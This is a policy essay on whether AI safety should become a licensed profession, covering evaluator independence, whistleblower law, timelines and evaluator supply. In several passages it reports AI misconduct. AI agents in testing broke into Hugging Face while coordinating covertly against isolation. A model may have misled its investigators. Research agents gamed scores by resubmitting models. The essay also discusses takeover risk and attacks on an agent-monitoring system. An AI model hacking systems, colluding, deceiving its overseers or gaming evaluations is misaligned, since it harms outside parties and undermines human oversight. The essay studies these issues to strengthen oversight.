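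*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work. Physical changes were harder to get through the organisation. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and they did not use safety research in their work. An observational study can't show how many accidents would have happened without these professionals. Some of the paperwork may also do good indirectly, for instance by making a manager think about a hazard before approving a job.

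The wider research on safety offers little evidence on this question either. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue that the field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. This weakens the case for putting AI safety inside safety engineering, since commercial flying may have become safe through better aircraft, pilots and regulators as much as through safety specialists. But the same doubt applies to auditors under California's AB 1405, since the internal controls they examine may be largely administrative safety work.

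### Why the successes showed up

Infection control and midwifery both dealt with frequent, countable harms. American hospitals had about 2 million infections a year, and mothers died in more than 6 of every 1,000 births. Both fields also had known remedies. Ignaz Semmelweis had presented evidence in 1847 that unclean hands spread childbed fever, so midwives trained under the midwifery laws could learn something useful. More recently, Dixon reports, two groups of intensive care units reduced bloodstream infections by about 65% with a few simple measures.

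The people who could reduce harm also received feedback on their results. Hospitals with the best programmes against wound infections reported infection rates to their surgeons, who could change how they operated. Midwives received less systematic feedback, though nurses and health officers supervised some of them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations similarly gives chief executives a grade for each plant.

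Some uses of AI meet all three conditions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge notes, and the model sometimes leaves out a patient's allergies. A trained staff member can check a sample of notes against the pharmacy's records, count the omissions, add an automatic check and tell the ward whether the number falls. A hospital group could run a small study like SENIC by placing such a person in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals.

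Other common harms meet only some of the conditions. Applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool rarely find out why, so someone has to look for the harm, as infection control nurses did. Cheating by AI agents is easy to count, and developers can learn about it within hours, but nobody has a reliable fix yet. When a chatbot gives bad advice to someone in distress, the company may never learn what happened afterward. Safety staff could still help in these cases, but they would first have to develop a way to count or remedy the harm.

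### Harms too rare to count

The number of harmful events largely determines whether a study can detect a profession's effect. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups of AI systems, only one of which has trained safety staff. The group without them suffers *N* harmful events, and the staff in the other group prevent a share *r*, leaving *N*(1 − *r*). The difference is *rN*. If the events are rare and independent, chance alone makes this difference vary by about √(*N*(2 − *r*)). To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times that variation, which gives

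*N* = 7.84(2 − *r*)/*r*²

For a 32% reduction, the best result in SENIC, *N* is about 130 events. For the 7% reduction in maternal deaths, *N* is about 3,100 deaths, which would have required about 480,000 births in each group at the death rates of the time. The table shows how long it would take to observe that many events.

| How often the harm happens without safety staff | Time to detect a 32% reduction | Time to detect a 7% reduction |
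|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times a day | About 3 hours | About 3 days |
| Once a week | About 2.5 years | About 60 years |
| Once a decade | About 1,300 years | About 31,000 years |

Real studies would take longer, because harms cluster and no two groups are quite alike. AI also changes so fast that a two-and-a-half-year study would begin and end with different models.

Even if a profession greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe, its effect would be very hard to detect from the record. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is 5%, and an effective profession would halve it to 2.5%. The probability of a decade without a catastrophe is then 95% if the profession achieves nothing and 97.5% if it works. Such a decade should therefore barely change anyone's opinion about whether the profession works. For the same reason, critics could not use the lack of a visible benefit as evidence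 that it had failed.

Supporters would have to rely on indirect measures, such as near misses. Anthropic's four known cases of models breaking into real computer systems are far too few for a comparison that needs 130. Companies could get larger numbers by planting faults or staging attacks and counting how many their safety staff caught. This would be better than counting reports or certificates because it would measure something the staff had done. But in Hsu and colleagues' review, hospitals with certified infection control staff did not consistently have fewer infections, even though those staff did better on indirect measures.

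## Whether safety staff and evaluators can say no

Safety staff prevent harm only if the people in charge act on the staff's findings. An executive can overrule them, dismiss them or hire someone more agreeable, and a company can decide which outside evaluators get access to its systems. Staff and evaluators therefore need protection when they reach an unwelcome conclusion, and someone needs the power to stop a project if that conclusion is right.

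### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats later sent to the company. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick for the models to ship on schedule.

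OpenAI let METR investigate the break-in and assigned Tomek Korbak, one of its safety researchers, to work with the evaluators. The company dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1.

The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source and suspected the three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had brought into its investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later the company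 fired all three. Neither side seems to dispute this sequence of events.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. In a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI accused the three of breaking clear policies on sensitive information and of a breach of trust that went beyond what they had described. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The company has not said publicly what information it accuses them of mishandling.

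The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders, and that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal against AI designs that hide a model's reasoning, but says OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets first. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the email nearly a year before, and the spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

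Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish. But the dismissals could frighten other employees whatever the motive. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody would have to guess. Employees who have to guess will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

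### What a code, a licence or a protected post would have changed

A professional code could have supplied those rules. For example, it might require a member working with an evaluator to answer questions about safety and to use a channel that the employer can inspect, but allow the member to withhold details of a model's design. Both sides could then have compared the researchers' conduct with rules written before the dispute. But a code binds the members of a profession, not their employer, so OpenAI could still have dismissed the researchers.

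A company can dismiss a licensed engineer too. But if the three had been licensed, a disciplinary board could have examined the evidence in confidence afterwards and said whether they had done anything wrong. Instead, their reputations depend on competing statements on social media. If the board had found against them, OpenAI's account would have been more credible.

A post created by law would go further. NiFhaolain and colleagues want the law to protect AI Architects from dismissal for putting the public first. That protection might not have covered Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who were not refusing to approve a product. The proposal fits the earlier warning about monitoring much better. If OpenAI had needed an Architect's approval to test its most capable agents, executives would have had to convince the Architect that the monitoring was adequate, even if they were short of time.

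California already protects some AI safety staff without requiring them to belong to a profession. Under SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can grant temporary relief, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other staff.

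SB 53 would probably not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, which is not on the law's list of recipients for employee reports. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and he would have a better claim if OpenAI had fired him for that. Even then, his concern would have to involve a catastrophic risk, which according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A fear that future models will be harder to monitor may not qualify.

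LawAI also criticises the fine for retaliation, which is capped at $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company of that size takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent because a court can award damages.

### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

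On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints would not seal in such cold. That evening they told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch Challenger below 53°F (12°C).

NASA officials were dismayed, and Thiokol's executives asked for a break. According to an engineering ethics textbook from Cengage (2019), senior vice-president Jerald Mason told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then withdrew the recommendation. Challenger exploded the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

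Thiokol's engineers had the expertise that people hope a profession would bring to AI safety, and Lund had a senior position, but he was also an executive whose customer wanted to launch. NASA also required each contractor to certify in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, a Thiokol manager signed a certificate for the boosters on January 9 that did not mention the known O-ring problems. Requiring a signature on AI products could fail in the same way unless the person signing had to list unresolved problems and could refuse to sign.

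The officials who gave final approval to launch Challenger never learned of the engineers' objections. The Rogers Commission concluded that they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA project manager who took part in the teleconference where the engineers objected, testified that he had decided not to pass the objections up. The engineers needed a rule that unresolved objections must reach whoever makes the decision more than they needed better credentials.

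Colleagues' silence also weakened the objection. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012) describes Boisjoly and four other engineers arguing late into the night. But in *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalled that only he and Arnie Thompson kept arguing, while two others said a few sentences and the rest said nothing. After the disaster, Mason talked to some of those who had kept quiet and took what they told him as support for the decision to launch. A code requiring every engineer to state a view during the discussion would have made that harder.

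Boisjoly gave the Rogers Commission memos showing what the company had known. By his account, an executive rebuked him for exposing the company's problems, and the company kept him away from NASA and from most of the joint's redesign. It also promoted some people who had stayed silent. The company restored his old duties after angry senators intervened, but he considered the change superficial and stopped work that July. He later lived on disability pay of 60% of his salary. This is one man's account, but it suggests that even a congressional inquiry can do little for an engineer whose managers no longer want him.

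### When the client pays

An outside evaluator isn't employed by the company but can lose its business by saying no. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate the safety of bundled loans. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while one that agreed faced penalties only years later, and these were never large enough to threaten its survival. The government had approved the agencies, as California plans to do with AI evaluators.

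Arthur Andersen's failure is harder for supporters of a new profession to explain, because accountants already had licences, a code of conduct and long training. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after misleading investors about its finances. The damage to Andersen's reputation then drove away its other clients, but too late to help Enron's investors. Penalties can also be small. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would be left.

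The same evaluators could make the public much safer or provide cover for a dangerous model, depending on who chooses them and which reports are published. Suppose five evaluators each wrongly approve a dangerous model 10% of the time, independently of the others. If a company has to accept the first verdict, the chance of a wrong approval is 10%. If it can keep asking until someone approves and publish only that report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five must examine the model and publish, the chance that none of them objects is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The last figure is far too optimistic, since real evaluators share methods and make some of the same mistakes.

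### What evaluators said about their own independence

METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, as disclosed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators used the credits to have AI read the transcripts, which were far too numerous to read themselves. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

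OpenAI also set the scope. METR could study the agents' behaviour up to July 13, but not their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

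Those conclusions were still damaging to OpenAI, despite the free credits and good relationship. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI extended the investigators' visit from two days to six and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The more serious limit was on the questions METR could investigate.

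METR gets most of its funding from donations and accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies. But it needs the companies' cooperation. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reported. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have worked together before. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR also has to compete with the companies for staff.

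Companies control evaluators' time as well. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four. The voluntary standard AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to narrow its tests, and narrower tests can miss problems even when the evaluator is honest.

For-profit evaluators may have a further conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it from the inside. Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses, and neither company mentioned this in its announcement.

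### Changing who pays and who chooses

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A pool would remove the direct link between a favourable report and the next fee. It could also have paid for METR to use another company's model, though OpenAI might have refused to let a rival's system read its transcripts. But more money would not end METR's dependence on the companies for access, which is why it feels pressure even though it takes no fees from them.

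California's November report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators, so that a company could not replace a critical evaluator with a more lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make evaluators improve their methods. But if companies choose, he expects evaluators to compete on speed and cost while meeting only the minimum standard. Letting companies choose is the greater danger, because governments can fund research on better tests separately. Only a few dozen organisations do this work, however, so an official looking for a team to test a model's knowledge of biology might have little choice.

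The evaluators who signed the September letter wanted several groups to have the same access as a company's own safety staff. This would make it harder for a company to hide one critical report behind a favourable one. But each additional group could also leak information. Anthropic has promised METR "employee-like access", the Journal reports, but Anthropic tells its employees not to share the designs of its models. And if a company picks all the groups, each still has a reason to soften its criticism.

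### Control over what evaluators publish

Evaluators with full editorial control could publish findings the company disliked. But companies fear exposing their trade secrets, and they can refuse the next investigation as long as investigations are voluntary. As a compromise, METR stated at the front of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. Readers can use this statement to judge how far to trust the report, though they can't learn from it what OpenAI removed.

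A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. If companies would not agree, the commenter suggested requiring both by law for incidents above a set severity. This would address METR's worry, because a company could no longer avoid an investigation by withdrawing its invitation.

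Investigators would also need a right to evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. Companies will resist the training data searches most, since these would expose some of their most valuable secrets. A law could let investigators see such material while limiting what they publish about it.

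### Protecting people who speak and punishing those who approve

California's report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Outside evaluators need it too, but Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators removed their protection from SB 53 at the last minute. A company can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from warning a regulator, even about an imminent danger.

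Ganz and Koch's more basic objection is that relying on whistleblowers makes public safety depend on people willing to risk their careers. The authorities must also be able to understand the warning. In a survey of frontier AI company employees by Koch's own organisation, no respondent was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Companies can reasonably object that wider whistleblower protection puts their secrets at risk, but a law covering only reports to regulators and approved evaluators would meet much of that objection.

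Personal liability would give evaluators and engineers a reason to resist a client or employer who wanted an easy approval. A malpractice claim or the loss of a licence would threaten their careers, while a small fine on a large firm would not. But an evaluator who fears a lawsuit may refuse to assess the most dangerous models or write reports with too many caveats to be useful. The penalty for a mistake about a rare catastrophe may also come years later, as it did for the rating agencies. Liability for a bad approval would not help someone like Boisjoly, who objected and was ignored.

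### How much a profession would add

Andersen's accountants failed to protect the public despite belonging to a well-established profession, while METR's staff, who belong to no licensed profession, published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. In the nuclear industry, peer pressure worked partly because a regulator could close a plant. These cases suggest that independence depends mostly on who pays safety staff and evaluators, who controls their access, who can dismiss them, and whether the company needs anyone's approval to go ahead. Law and funding can determine all of these for any occupation. For instance, California's rule on the burden of proof applies to an AI safety employee with or without a licence.

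A law that requires someone to approve an AI model would work better if AI safety were a profession. The legislature has to specify who is competent to approve the model and what they must check first. If that person refuses, a shared professional standard makes it less likely that a replacement will agree. A professional body could not restore the job of a member who lost it for following the standard, but it could support them.

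Legislators could protect conversations between safety staff and evaluators before a profession forms. But no professional body has written down what a careful safety researcher may tell an evaluator, so the first court to hear a case like Korbak's would then have to decide that itself.

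## Whether a profession can be built in time

Professional bodies usually work out their rules and exams over many years. Health physicists took their first certification exam 18 years after the first full-time radiation protection group began work. In 2017, a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI. Counting from that year, the same pace would put the first AI safety exam in 2035. Some people in the field expect the most dangerous period to come well before then, while others expect AI to change society over decades.

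### Three years or several decades

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody could stop them. According to the transcript, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he had no quantitative model and regarded any number as a subjective opinion. He thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could, which he hoped they would not do.

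Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had already put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He has probably become more worried since, because in two months he raised his estimate of the chance of continued acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds. METR's November study of Anthropic supports him on the speed of AI progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

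In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to test drugs. In an earlier AI Snake Oil essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take decades to transform society.

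METR's finding doesn't refute this view, which already allows for fast technical progress. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. It is harder for them to show that AI causes harm only after organisations adopt it. A biased hiring tool can hurt applicants only after employers buy it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and had no customers. Their view is therefore more convincing for everyday harms than for a loss of control that begins inside an AI company.

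If Christiano is right about the next three years, an exam in 2035 would come about six years too late. Governments and companies would do better to put today's safety engineers and evaluators to work immediately under existing rules. If change takes decades, a new profession would have time to justify the effort of founding it. But Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve today's professions as they are, and the earlier essay predicts that controlling AI will become a growing part of most people's jobs. In that case, nurses, bank staff and engineers may all need some training in AI safety, whether or not the field has its own specialists.

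A profession could be useful even if we accept the short view. Christiano's September figures imply an 85% chance of no such catastrophe within three years, and in most of those futures somebody will still have to check AI systems in 2030. It would make sense to start building the profession now if this didn't take scarce people away from urgent work.

### How soon each measure could start

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, fears that AI systems could begin doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective on the day the governor signs it, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses. In a special session, they could pass it by a simple majority, and it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

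Companies can move faster by contract. OpenAI's chief executive promised on September 12 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but found that the agreements gave them less access than promised. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

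The table compares these measures with the two dates that worry Wiblin and Christiano.

| Measure | Earliest likely start | Before summer 2027? | Before November 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with outside evaluators | About two months after a company agrees | Yes | Yes |
| California law from a special session | About three months after the session ends | Perhaps | Yes |
| California law by the ordinary route | January 2028 | No | Yes |
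| Professional exam at the health physicists' pace | 2035 | No | No |

AI companies can therefore hire safety engineers from other fields quickly, but giving those engineers legal powers takes longer. A safety engineer who joins an AI company next month will have only the authority that the company allows. Existing law helps a little, since California's attorney general could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without a new statute, but a lawsuit comes after the harm.

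### How many evaluators there are

New laws could soon require far more evaluation. Under a law Illinois passed in July, auditors must check whether AI companies keep their own promises. A Massachusetts bill would add independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to do this work, and that training more may take longer than many supporters realise.

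OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluation groups give a rough idea of how many people the work requires. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. If all four groups sent teams of that size and replaced them every four months, OpenAI would need 24 evaluators at any time. At the same rate, the six companies that have promised the White House to hire outside auditors would need 144.

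METR, the best-known evaluator, has about 35 staff, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Vals, a company that tests models for their developers, grew from eight to 25 people in less than a year and plans to hire 10 to 15 more, Inc. Russia reports. AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, was raising money for 14 staff in January. These three average about 25 people. If the world's few dozen evaluation organisations were all that size, they would employ roughly 900 people. Most are probably smaller, so several hundred is a better guess.

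Far fewer could examine a frontier AI company in depth. Vals, for example, mainly tests how well models do practical work in law, finance and programming, although it also covers cybersecurity and biological risks. Assigning 144 people to full-time inspections would take a large share of qualified evaluators away from research, government institutes and incident investigations.

More money wouldn't quickly solve this. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent rather than money, even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI's target is $13 million for 14 people over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, METR's commitments would pay its present staff for more than four years. AI companies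 also hire away outside experts. Hashim reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who compared AI safety with aviation and medicine, has gone to Google DeepMind.

Small teams can still find important problems. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, but they examined only that system. After Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

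### Retraining safety engineers

There are far more safety engineers. The United States alone probably has around 20,000 health and safety engineers, though many work on hazards such as machinery and fire and have never analysed complex software. If one in 100 moved into AI, that would add 200 people, more than the 144 in the estimate above.

How soon retrained safety engineers would be useful depends on the task. Nobody seems to have measured how long retraining takes, but AI safety fellowships last a few months. An experienced safety engineer could probably learn enough in that time to examine a company's monitoring, access controls and plans for shutting a model down. Designing a test for abilities that a model may be hiding is closer to machine learning research. An engineer without that background might need several years, which is too long if the danger comes by 2029.

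Evaluators, by contrast, know how models behave, but many would have to learn how to analyze hazards, document evidence and question a company's managers. A course could teach the methods in weeks or months, but learning when to distrust a manager's answer takes supervised practice, and few people have the experience to supervise it.

Mixed teams would shorten the wait, because the engineers could start on the company's controls while the evaluators tested its models. Some shortage would remain, and two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin's publication, Transformer, that they were writing a bill under which the government would do some of the evaluation until enough independent organisations existed.

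### AI agents as safety researchers

AI could also reduce the number of people needed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another AI checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned.

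A method's score on each test was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance. Raising a model from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. With two tests, a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, and a method that improved performance on only one test would score zero.

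The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

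The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, the costs matter to anyone planning a profession. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the computers that trained the models. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours, at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

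All this depended on having a test for each failure. Nobody can write a test for a failure nobody has noticed, and some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If each experiment took two days instead of half an hour, the same computers could run only about a hundredth as many. Chen and colleagues warn that AI alignment might then improve more slowly than AI capabilities, which are easier to measure.

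The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 served as the agent, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three roles, which is the kind of common cause failure that safety engineers look for.

### What would be left to people

The agents did best at work with measurable answers, which is also the easiest work to test in an exam. If a professional body certified people mainly in that work, AI might be able to do most of its members' work before the first of them qualified. The body would do better to train people for tasks that are harder to automate.

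One advantage people still have over AI models is in judging evidence. In November, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People's advantage may not last. Human experts are also not a very reliable standard, since safety researchers in the TASTE experiment often disagreed about which proposals were better. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI systems.

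Human evaluators would then spend much of their time checking the AI reviewers. If a person needed an hour to examine each of the 1,601 attempts, reading them all would take 40 working weeks. A random sample of 100 would take two and a half weeks to read and, at the 2.4% cheating rate that Chen and colleagues found, would have a 91% chance of including at least one case. Evaluators could therefore use a sample to show that agents cheat, but they would miss most of the individual cases.

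Setting the acceptable level of risk is a different kind of task, because greater ability doesn't give anyone the right to do it. An AI system might estimate that releasing a model three months early would speed up medical research but add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster. Under Starr's division of labour, the public and its representatives would still decide whether to accept that trade-off. Evaluators can make sure that legislators understand the estimate and how uncertain it is.

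A person also has to answer for the decision, because an AI agent has no licence to lose and can't pay damages. If AI does most of the research and testing, a country may need only a few people to sign for the results.
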